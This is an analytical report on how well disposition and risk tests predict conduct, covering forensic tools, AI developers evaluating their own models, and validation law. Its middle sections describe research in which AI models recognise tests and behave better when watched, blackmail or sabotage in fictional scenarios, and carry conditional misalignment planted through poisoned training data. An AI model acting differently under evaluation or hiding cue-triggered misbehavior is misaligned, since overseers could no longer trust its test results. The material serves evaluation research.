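A tool's designers and independent researchers usually study different people, so their results can differ for many reasons. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues (2013) avoided this problem by giving all the experts the same files and changing only which side seemed to be paying them.

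Researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a free workshop on two tools, the PCL-R and the Static-99R. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 people from 15 states attended, and 108 returned three weeks later to score files for $100 each. The experts believed they were being paid to work on a real legal case. A lawyer met them for about 15 minutes and told some that he worked for the prosecution and others that he worked for the defense.

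RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), a repost of a forensic psychologist's account, gives parts of his script. He told the defense group that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and the prosecution group that the offenders prosecutors bring to trial are more likely than others to reoffend. He hinted to both groups that more work might follow. The experts then scored the same three or four offenders from identical files. Four experts guessed that the job was not real, and the researchers discarded their data.

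| | PCL-R | Static-99R |
|---|---|---|
| How experts score it | Partly by judging traits, such as whether the person is glib | Mostly by counting facts in the file |
| How much higher the prosecution side scored | About 3 points out of 40 on each of the three main files | Less, and statistically significant on only one of four files |
| Opposing pairs of experts more than two standard errors apart in the expected direction | 29% | 18% to 20% |

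The largest difference between the two sides' scores was .85 standard deviations. A difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time.

Two standard errors on the PCL-R is about six points. One of the researchers told Pacific Standard that normal variation would put fewer than 3% of pairs that far apart in the expected direction, so the observed 29% looks like a tenfold increase. But experts on the same side also disagreed widely. On one file, the prosecution experts' scores ranged from about 12 to 35. If the 3-point gap between the sides equals .85 standard deviations, the standard deviation within each side was about 3.5 points. About 11% of pairs would then be at least six points apart in the expected direction even if scores didn't depend on which side hired the expert. Adding the 3-point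 gap raises this to 27%. On this estimate, allegiance more than doubled the number of large disagreements in that direction, but many would have occurred without it.

Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, the difference can't have come from lawyers picking sympathetic experts. In real cases, experts' own choices about which side to work for may widen the difference. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. About 9% would work only for the defense, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for either side. None would work only for the prosecution.

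The Static-99R's factual items seem to limit the effect of allegiance on scores, but experts still have to interpret the total. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports that a survey by Chevalier and colleagues found that experts reported and interpreted Static-99R scores differently depending on which side usually hired them. Interpretation matters because the choice of norms alone can change the predicted risk, as it did in the Swedish study of the scale.

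Later experiments have produced weaker results. Otzipka and Volbert had 159 people with training in the subject assess a witness's credibility for the defense, the prosecution side or the court. The three groups gave similar credibility ratings, but those working for the defense put more emphasis on evidence against the witness than those working for the prosecution side. A structured method for comparing rival explanations did not reduce this difference. In another study they describe, letters from opposing sides did not create any allegiance. The effect seems to be real but unreliable, and to depend on how much the task leaves to judgment.

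### Developers that test their own models

An AI developer often writes the test, trains the model being tested, holds the deployment data and supplies the model that grades the answers. A publisher of hiring tests has less control because it usually depends on employers for records of job performance.

This control does not always inflate scores. Epoch AI ran its own tests of models released between 2023 and 2025 on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and most developers' reported scores closely matched its results. But a multiple-choice test has an answer key, so it leaves the grader even less room for judgment than the Static-99R does, whereas disposition tests usually leave more.

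Outsiders can rarely make such comparisons. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled about 100,000 published results and found that 98.2% of model-test pairs had a score from only one party. When several organizations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different test settings could explain these differences as well as bias could. Where both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders gave only 16.6% of them. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that only 8 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models included any third-party evaluation.

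Developers can also select which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one company privately tested 27 variants of a model on a popular ranking before releasing one. If all 27 had been equally good, the best score would still have been about two standard errors too high by luck. Outside evaluators can have financial interests too. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that Scale AI ranks models from OpenAI and Cohere, which are its customers.

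A grading model may favor answers like its own, even though it has no financial interest in the results. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven models graded their own conversations and each other's. After the researchers adjusted for each model's ability and how generously it graded, all eleven had favored their own work, by an average of 2.6 points. If each model were equally likely to favor or disfavor its own work, all eleven would favor it about once in 2,000 times. Hiding the models' names does little to prevent this bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, revealing which model had written each answer slightly reduced it.

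A bias of a few points matters most when models' scores are close. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the apparent order of the models changed when the researchers excluded judges from each model's own provider. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, the conclusions about how the models compared were stable across judges. Who writes the questions may matter less than who grades the answers, at least when the answers are clearly right or wrong. *SemVerBench* (2026), a test about software versions, found no significant advantage for models on questions written by models from their own company, and Gemini scored 14 points lower on those from its own company.

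### The deployment forecasts

Williams and colleagues work at OpenAI, which trained the models they studied, held the conversations and supplied the grader, GPT-5 Thinking. They registered their scoring rules and statistical tests along with their forecasts, so they could not choose the most favourable rules and tests afterwards. They also disclosed two errors found after they saw the outcomes, and correcting each one made their method look worse.

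The registration still protects some claims better than others. The table gives p-values at three stages for whether the simulation predicted misbehavior better than two alternatives. A low value is evidence that it did.

| Stage | Against the previous model's rates | Against OpenAI's existing test |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of March 6, before release | .64 | .13 |
| Revised forecasts of April 20, before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | .20 | .006 |
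| Corrected analysis, after the team saw the outcomes | .66 | .047 |

The forecasts that existed when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 did not clearly beat either alternative. The April forecasts clearly beat the existing test, and that comparison was a fair test of the improved simulation, but they could not have informed the release decision. The paper says the corrected result of .047 should not count as confirmatory.

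No outside team appears to have replicated these forecasts, and none could do so fully without OpenAI's data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (June 2026), Sheahan and Carroll proposed using the public WildChat conversations as a partial substitute. They used these conversations to rank 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as the judge, and acknowledged that the judge might be "marking its own homework". The ranking barely changed when they switched to another judge, o3, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

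Their comparison with Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, is more reassuring. Both methods covered 11 models, and they agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. If each company's method strongly favored its own models, the results should have differed more often. However, newer models tended to do better on both, which would produce much of this agreement even if each method had a small bias.

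OpenAI could let an outside team choose a random sample of the real conversations, under privacy controls, and grade them without seeing the forecasts. The company with the negotiating agents could do the same with its logs. That company could also repeat Murrie's experiment on its grading model by giving the model the same transcripts twice, telling it once that it works for the agents' developer and once that it works for a supplier. If the model counted fewer breaches when told it worked for the developer, the company would know that the assigned side affects the model's grading, and by how much.

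## How AI models differ from human test-takers

So far the company has taken its expectations mostly from tests of people. This relies on an argument from precedent:

1. Tests of people's dispositions predict later conduct modestly, with correlations mostly between .1 and .4.
2. Tests of AI dispositions resemble those tests in the ways that affect accuracy.
3. So tests of AI dispositions will probably predict conduct about equally well.

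Decades of hiring research support the first premise. The second is much less certain, because some differences between models and applicants should make prediction worse and others should make it better.

### What counts as one test-taker

In hiring, each applicant is one test-taker. For the company's agents, the test-taker could be a set of weights, the weights with a particular system prompt, or a whole agent with its tools and memory. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, add that a model might be more like a population, since it learned from text by many people and each run draws one response from what it learned. Which of these counts as the test-taker matters because, as they point out, nobody can validate a test on a single individual.

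It also changes what a correlation means. Suppose the company runs two models under three system prompts each.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, test score | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Model A, agreements kept | 95% | 96% | 97% | 96% |
| Model B, test score | 80 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Model B, agreements kept | 90% | 91% | 92% | 91% |

Within each model, scores and conduct correlate perfectly across prompts, so the company can rely on the test to choose a prompt. But the test would lead it to choose the wrong model, because B scores higher but keeps fewer agreements. The correlation across all six rows of results is −.54, which doesn't help with either choice. A correlation across kinds of behavior, such as OpenAI's .91, only shows whether a developer can tell common from rare misbehavior.

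Employers use hiring tests to choose between individuals, so the figure comparable to a hiring test's validity is the correlation across models if a company is choosing a model, or across whole agents if it is choosing agents. Running the same model again doesn't add an individual to the sample. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked each model every question 30 times but weighted the answers so that each model counted once.

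Models may also differ from each other less than people do, which would lower validity as range restriction does. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), models generally scored higher than people on four of five personality traits, and their scores varied less. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from very few originals, so independent models are also scarce.

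### Whether test items mean the same thing

A personality questionnaire works for people because answers to its items vary together in a particular pattern. Someone who agrees with "I am talkative" will usually disagree with "I am quiet", and neither answer reveals much about how tidy that person is. Psychologists use factor analysis to find groups of items whose answers vary together, called factors. If the items form different factors in models, a model's "extraversion" score doesn't mean the same thing as a person's.

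Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a questionnaire that measures five traits. To get varied answers, they told the models to play 100 different characters. No model's answers showed the five factors found in people's answers. Yet Llama 2 scored higher than people (.94 versus .87) on the usual measure of whether items agree with each other, so a developer who checked only that measure would have thought the test worked well.

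Peereboom and colleagues compared answers from 365 people with answers from about 400 runs of each of three GPT models. On a questionnaire about six personality traits, the expected factors fitted the human answers moderately well, but the analysis produced no usable result for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which left no variation in those items to analyze. On a second questionnaire, about traits such as sadism, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no sign of a common factor.

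Both studies looked at variation within a model, across characters or runs, whereas a company choosing a model needs to know what differs between models. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, examined this in 56 models and 20,993 people. They treated each answer as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise.

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, and b is a tendency to pick high or low numbers whatever the item says. For neuroticism, k is 1 for items such as "I worry about things" and −1 for items such as "I keep my cool". The trait therefore moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction. If trait and bias are unrelated, and averaging over many items removes the noise, the two averages correlate across respondents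 at

r = (variance of b − variance of θ) / (variance of b + variance of θ),

and the bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the differences between respondents. For neuroticism, r was −.82 in people and .68 in models, so bias accounts for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Over all five traits, the shares were 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models.

Agreement bias could ruin a badly designed cooperation test. Suppose agreeing with an item always counts as cooperative, and bias accounts for 84% of the variance in scores. If real cooperativeness correlates at .30 with conduct and the bias is unrelated to conduct, the scores will correlate with conduct at only .30 × √.16 = .12. The company can cancel the bias by making disagreement the cooperative answer to half the items. The problem may be smaller in the best models. Most of the 56 models tested were open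 models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the ten proprietary ones showed less bias, though still more than the average person.

Other influences affect scores on many traits at once. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from empathy to mindfulness and found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in scores. This dimension seems to reflect partly how readily a model claims inner experiences and partly how much it favors socially desirable answers. Two models' "empathy" scores may therefore differ for reasons that have little to do with how the models treat users.

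Models have stable differences that neither bias nor noise can explain. *Machine individuality* (Wulff, 2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on the kinds of qualities psychologists study, and attributed 16.9% of the variance to each model's own consistent reactions to particular words. But differences in how models rate words may not carry over to how they act.

Items written for AI could fix the mismatch in meaning, and Contreras tested whether they also predict behavior. His items concerned habits such as refusing harmless requests, and formed five factors that held up in repeated analyses. He then had 151 people rate the models' replies to everyday prompts. On average, the models' self-descriptions correlated at only .09 with these ratings (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). The ratings were reliable enough that the correlations could have reached .55 to .78.

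The correlation was −.14 for caution, the trait that people rated most reliably. It was highest for wordiness, at .40, but the confidence interval included zero. Multiple-choice scenarios and direct questions ranked the models in unrelated orders, so the scenarios could not replace direct questions.

Given this evidence, the company should expect a questionnaire about a model's own habits to predict its behavior less well than an integrity test predicts a job applicant's. The finding doesn't apply to tests of what the model does, because these don't depend on how it describes itself.

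### Faking and recognizing a test

Applicants can fake better scores on integrity and personality tests, yet the scores keep some validity. A simple model shows how both can be true. Let honest scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a validity of .30. Faking adds an amount that varies between people with a standard deviation of s, is unrelated to their honest scores, and correlates at c with good conduct. Then

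validity = (.30 + c × s) / √(1 + s²).

If everyone inflates their score by the same amount, s is 0 and validity doesn't change, because the ranking stays the same. If s is .5 and faking is unrelated to conduct, validity drops only to .27. But if s is 1 and c is −.30, so that people who fake more tend to behave worse, validity drops to zero.

Models also gave more socially desirable answers to personality questions once they could infer that someone was evaluating them, according to research by Salecha and colleagues described in *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026). Models can often infer this from the wording. Song and colleagues asked models which trait or value an item measured. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored .69 to .83 for standard questionnaires but only .09 for realistic questions and replies. When the team rewrote the questionnaire items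 to be less obvious, the results agreed somewhat better with the models' preferences among realistic replies.

Models can also recognize tests that aren't questionnaires. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of its own work and judge whether each came from a test. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. GPT-5.2 seems to have based most of these judgments on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

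A model that can identify a finished transcript as a test may still take a test without considering whether it is one. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included explicit statements that it was being evaluated in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Reasoning about how someone would oversee or grade its work was much more common, appearing in 62% and 76% of test runs, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

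Job applicants also know they are taking a test, so awareness alone doesn't make AI tests worse than hiring tests. The danger is that a model may behave well only when it detects a test. Suppose an agent suspects tests at the rates above, and breaks 5% of its agreements when it thinks a situation is real but none when it suspects a test. In a test it recognizes 98.9% of the time, it would break about 55 agreements per 100,000, compared with about 4,730 in use. If all agents did this to the same degree, the test could still rank them correctly, but any predicted rate would be far too low. If only some did, those agents would look safest. Nobody seems to have measured how c varies across models, so this difference lowers expected validity by an unknown amount.

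### Training on the test

An applicant can practice for an integrity test, but a developer can train a model on thousands of scenarios like those in the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this kind of training at Anthropic. Their tests gave Claude Sonnet 4 fictional situations where it could reach a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22% of runs.

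Training on about 10,000 transcripts of good conduct in similar scenarios lowered the rate of misbehavior on the test to 15%. When the model also explained its ethical reasons in the transcripts, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these transcripts lowered it to about 1%. But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, improved the test results as much and also improved the audit results.

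The same problem occurred in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from those scenarios it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. An employer would have a similar problem if one applicant had memorized the answer key. Such training lowers a test's validity, and a validity coefficient calculated from models without it would not show the loss. The company should therefore ask developers what their training data contained and keep some of its own test items secret.

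Training can also leave a model with bad behavior that appears only under certain cues, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) call *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when they added "in the maritime industry".

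The effect was larger in models trained on a mixture of code with hidden security flaws and harmless chat. When flawed code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when a system prompt asked it to format its answers like code. Further training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations made models look safe on standard questions without removing the misalignment.

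These patterns resemble the if-then ones that Mischel and Shoda found in children, except that a tester might never think to try the cue. Suppose 1% of the company's negotiations contain such a cue and an agent misbehaves in 22.3% of those. It will misbehave about 223 times in 100,000 negotiations, but in a test without the cue it will appear almost never to misbehave. The experiments were small and artificial, so the rates are weak evidence about commercial models.

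### What a tester can do only with a model

A company can ask a model the same question thousands of times, which removes nearly all the chance error from its score, but the gain in validity may be small. If a test of people has a validity of .30 and a reliability of .80, removing the error would raise its validity only to .30 / √.80 = .34. In Contreras's study, scores from different runs correlated at .965 or more but barely predicted behavior. Repetition is more useful for measuring how often a model does something, especially if the behavior is uncommon.

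Resetting a model helps more because each run can start from the same state, whereas a person remembers the first version of a question when answering the second. Sühr and colleagues point out in *Position* that researchers can therefore change one feature, such as the order of the answers, and observe its effect directly. The company could replay a negotiation with and without a remark that the conversation is a test. If the agent keeps more agreements with the remark, the company has measured part of the effect of test awareness, which employers can't easily do with applicants. Starting each item in a fresh conversation also prevents earlier questions from influencing later behavior, as they did in the sycophancy study.

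The largest advantage of testing a model rather than a person is that a company can put the model in copies of real work. The closest human equivalent is a work sample, which mostly measures maximal performance, or how well people do when they try their best. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, all three of their measures of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in actual use. A replay can thus come much closer than a work sample to measuring typical performance, or how the test-taker usually behaves.

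Replays also include cues that no tester thought of. In the example above, 2,000 randomly chosen negotiations would contain about 20 with the cue, and the agent would misbehave in four or five of them. Replays should therefore have higher validity than a questionnaire, and perhaps higher than tests of people. Nobody has yet shown this, because the forecasts from real conversations covered too few models to calculate a correlation across models.

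## What professional standards and the law require of validation evidence

No law appears to require an AI developer to publish a validity coefficient for its disposition tests. Several laws require testing, but a duty to test is different from a duty to validate the test. If a law required a developer to give every negotiating agent a cooperation test, the developer could comply with a test that predicts nothing. A duty to validate would also require evidence that agents with better scores later keep more agreements. Psychologists accepted such a duty for tests of people decades ago, and American courts have enforced a version of it since the 1970s.

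### Standards for psychological tests

The main professional code is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three American associations for education research, psychology and educational measurement. It requires test makers to provide evidence for each way they recommend using the scores. If a company wants to use a cooperation test both to rank AI agents and to decide which ones can work unsupervised, it needs evidence for both uses.

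When the evidence is a relation between scores and a criterion, the *Standards* require a report to include:

- a description of the sample, in as much detail as is practical;
- information about how suitable the criterion is and how well the researchers measured it;
- the outcomes at different score levels, if the makers say that a certain score predicts good or bad performance;
- the coefficients before and after any correction for range restriction or unreliability, with the method and all the statistics used.

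The last requirement lets readers who distrust a correction redo it with a reliability estimate they find more realistic, which they can't do from the corrected figure alone.

The *Standards* set no minimum validity, and no agency enforces them directly. A committee announced in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) is revising them, and AERA and NCME, two of the three associations, were still inviting their members' input at meetings in 2026. Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, in *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, report that respondents wanted the new edition to address AI and automation. They presumably meant AI that writes or scores tests for people, which is a different problem from testing an AI model's dispositions.

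SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) apply the same ideas to hiring. Researchers should choose a criterion because it matters at work and they can measure it well, not because the data are available. If they use the same data to choose or weight items and to estimate validity, they should check the estimate on new cases or adjust it for shrinkage. The *Principles* also allow an employer to rely on studies from elsewhere if the jobs and applicants are similar enough. The company could therefore use a vendor's evidence only if the vendor had tested comparable agents doing comparable work.

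### Standards for prediction studies

Studies of how well risk tools predict violence have their own reporting checklist, the 50-item RAGEE statement. Jay Singh, who led the review of authorship bias, published it with an international panel of experts in 2015. The checklist includes who scored the tool and how they were trained, how long the follow-up lasted, and how the researchers defined and detected the outcome.

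TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a similar checklist of 27 items for medical prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. Authors must define the outcome and the period over which the model predicts it, explain how they chose the sample size, and give performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups. The checklist covers calibration as well as discrimination, so a report that gave only an AUC would be incomplete. Authors must also disclose funding and conflicts of interest, and say where readers can find the protocol and registration, if they exist.

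A study can report everything on these lists and still be badly designed. PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool for judging a study's quality. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, grouped under participants and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis. One concern is whether the people who determined the outcome knew the predictions. The company would have this problem if the engineers who labelled breaches could see each agent's cooperation score, because they might look harder for breaches by low scorers.

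Fazel and colleagues used an earlier version of PROBAST in their review of sentencing tools. They rated 14 of the 16 large, independent studies in their main analysis as having a high risk of bias, so size and independence were not enough to make a study sound.

None of these three documents is legally binding. Journals can require authors to complete the checklists, but a court or a company can use a tool whose makers never completed them.

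### When American employers have to validate a test

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), Black employees challenged a power company that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The US Supreme Court ruled that the requirements violated Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. An employer could defend such a requirement by showing that it was related to job performance, but the ruling did not specify how strong the evidence had to be.

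The Court was more specific in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). Shortly before the trial, a paper mill hired an industrial psychologist to validate its tests. He spent half a day at the plant and designed a concurrent study, which the plant's own officials carried out. The Court found four main faults with it:

- Test scores were significantly related to ratings in some groups of jobs but not others, and the mill had not analyzed the jobs to see what they had in common.
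- Supervisors compared employees using a vague standard, so nobody could tell what aspects of performance they had in mind.
- Most of the jobs studied were near the top of the career ladder, although the mill used the tests to fill entry-level jobs.
- The employees studied were experienced and white, whereas applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

These are faults in the criterion, the sample and the match between the study and the test's intended use. A developer would make the last two mistakes if it validated a test on single agents doing advanced work and then used it to select teams for routine work.

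In 1978 four federal agencies turned these principles into the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, an employer must validate a selection procedure only if it has an adverse impact, meaning that it disadvantages a racial, ethnic or sex group. Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. For example, if an employer hires 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another, the second group's rate is 70% of the first's, which is below the threshold.

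The rule is only a guide. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it involves very few people. For example, hiring three of five applicants from one group and two of five from another gives a ratio of .67, but the difference is one hire.

To defend a procedure with criterion-related evidence, an employer generally has to show a correlation that is significant at the 5% level. The Guidelines set no minimum size for the correlation, although they call for closer review when a procedure with a weak correlation has a large adverse impact. Significance alone is a poor standard because it depends heavily on sample size. In a study of 60 people, the observed correlation must be at least .25 to be significant, and a test with a true validity of .20 would reach that only about one time in three. In a study of 10,000,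 even a nearly worthless correlation of .02 would be significant.

Under the Guidelines, an employer can't assume that a procedure is valid because of its name, its publisher's reputation, sales literature, testimonials or how many others use it. By this rule, neither the name "cooperation benchmark" nor popularity among AI developers would establish that a set of scenarios measures cooperation.

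The Guidelines require extensive documentation. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, counts 34 essential items for criterion-related studies, 19 for content studies and 25 for construct studies. The items include a full description of each criterion and how the researchers measured it, the average and spread of scores, and any statistical corrections. Like the *Standards*, the Guidelines also require the uncorrected coefficients.

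This system is an incomplete model for AI testing because it protects applicants from tests that select groups at unequal rates without justification, but doesn't protect employers or their customers from useless tests. An employer that hired by tossing a coin would have no duty to validate the coin, because on average it would select all groups at equal rates. With an AI disposition test, the main danger is that people will trust a useless test. Title VII also doesn't cover discrimination against AI agents.

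### The federal retreat from disparate-impact enforcement

The Guidelines depend on disparate-impact liability, the principle from *Griggs* that an employer can be liable for a practice's unequal effects without intending them. Congress wrote this principle into Title VII in 1991 as a three-step test. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. An employer that shows this can still lose if it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparity.

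The federal government is now withdrawing from this approach. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) notes that an April 2025 presidential order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that its Guidelines were unlawful and unconstitutional.

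The opinion argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. It also objects that the Guidelines require more than the statute does. It interprets business necessity as requiring only that a practice rationally serve a valid business purpose, and it presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are job-related. An employer would rarely need a validity study under this standard.

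The opinion's point about cost is reasonable. Few employers can carry out a study with 34 essential items, and many won't know whether they need one until they have analyzed their hiring data. But a test can look relevant and still fail to predict behavior, as did the sexism and racism questionnaires that Jung and colleagues gave to language models. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that whether a screening device measures what the job requires matters more now that AI systems screen applicants. She chaired the EEOC when it began applying existing civil rights law to these systems.

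The Guidelines' legal status is complicated because several agencies adopted them and the EEOC is withdrawing them in parts.

| Rule | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Title VII, including disparate impact | Unchanged; private plaintiffs can still sue |
| EEOC's guidance on validation | Planned for final rescission in November 2026, with effect from January 2027 |
| EEOC's recordkeeping requirements | Planned for rescission through a separate proposal |
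| References to the Guidelines in federal hiring rules | Removed from July 31, 2026 |
| State and local rules | Unchanged by the federal actions, and stricter in some places |

Most of this comes from National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), which warns that the agenda's dates are plans, not deadlines. Law360 reported that by October the rescission of the guidance had reached the White House for review. Even on the planned timetable, the guidance would still be in place in December. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported in June that the government had renewed approval for the recordkeeping rules until 2029, though the rules seem likely to end sooner.

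OPM, which manages the federal civil service, removed the Guidelines from its own rules but still requires hiring methods to be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis. NT Lakis reports the July change in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* and expects it to have little practical effect on private employers.

Rescission could leave private employers less certain of their position, because they could still be sued and would still have to prove that their tests were job-related, but would no longer have an official method for doing so. National Law Review describes it as an open question whether courts will keep using the Guidelines' principles. Courts could, since the principles reflect professional practice and Supreme Court decisions, and the EEOC's guidance never had the full force of law. EEOC (2026) states that its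 power to make binding rules under Title VII covers only procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts either.

### Risk tools in courts and prisons

Risk scores raise a different problem at sentencing, where the defendant can lose their liberty. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin partly because the judge had considered his scores from COMPAS, a risk tool. The developer kept the tool's method secret, so Loomis could not check how it had weighed the facts about him.

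The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed courts to use COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge must also have other reasons for the sentence. Any report containing the scores has to warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than identify high-risk individuals, that some studies had raised questions about racial disparities, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. It must also say that developers designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

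These warnings cover many of the points in the professional standards, including the intended use and the sample. But the court did not require anyone to do the missing Wisconsin study. It also set no minimum accuracy and did not explain how a judge should adjust for a warning that a tool may be inaccurate. A judge who reads that a score of 8 is unvalidated still doesn't know whether the real risk is higher or lower than the score implies.

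The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving a life sentence, challenged the prison service's use of five tools, including the PCL-R and the Static-99. He argued that nobody had shown them to be accurate for Indigenous prisoners. Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. The court ruled that the service had broken this law because it had known of the concern for years and done no research to resolve it, yet kept using the tools.

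The *Ewert* ruling therefore created a duty to investigate validity in a particular group. The court neither found the tools inaccurate for Indigenous prisoners nor banned them. It said the research results might require the service to change or stop its use of the tools, but it did not specify how much loss of accuracy would be too much. It also rejected Ewert's constitutional claims, so the duty rests on the wording of one statute.

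The U.S. First Step Act of 2018 imposes the clearest duty to validate. It required the Justice Department to create a risk assessment system for federal prisoners, which became PATTERN. A prisoner's risk category affects whether they can use credits from prison programs to leave prison earlier. The Act requires the department to review and statistically validate the system every year, publish the results, and check for unwarranted disparities between demographic groups with the same classification.

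The published revalidations have found problems that the original study could not. The 2021 review reported scoring errors, which led to a revised version of the tool. It also found that the tool ranked prisoners fairly well but overpredicted general reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners in some of its models, and underpredicted violent reoffending in some groups. If the law had not required the analysis to be repeated and published, these errors might have gone unnoticed for years, as the errors in the Dutch probation services' version of OxRec did.

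But the Act doesn't set a minimum AUC or a maximum calibration error, and doesn't define an unwarranted disparity. As the COMPAS dispute showed, a tool generally can't satisfy every definition of equal accuracy when base rates differ between groups. Even after the department has validated the tool as the Act requires, it still has to decide for itself whether the results are good enough.

### What AI laws and guidance require

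Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), many tools for hiring people or assessing the risk that someone will offend count as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against measures and probability thresholds that are set in advance and suit the intended purpose, state their accuracy in the instructions, and collect data on their performance throughout their lifetime. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these requirements, which were originally due to apply from August 2026.

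A provider therefore has to measure a system before and after release, but the Act doesn't explicitly require it to calculate how well the first results predicted the second. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include negotiating with suppliers, so the company's agents would probably fall outside these rules. The Act bans AI systems that use only a person's profile or personality traits to predict whether that person will commit a crime, even if validation shows that the predictions are accurate.

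Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, the kind the company might build its agents on. Developers of these models must evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including tests that try to provoke harmful behavior. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its safety chapter covers dispositions as well as capabilities. It lists tendencies that could create serious risk, such as deception, power-seeking, and collusion or conflict with other AI systems.

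The code comes closer to requiring validation than any other AI rule described here. Evaluations must be reproducible and have external validity, meaning that their results can be used as a proxy for the model's behavior outside the test. Signatories must also keep monitoring risks after release. But the code doesn't specify a criterion, a follow-up period or a measure of accuracy. So a developer could argue that its test is externally valid because the scenarios are realistic, although realism is closer to content evidence than to a comparison with later conduct.

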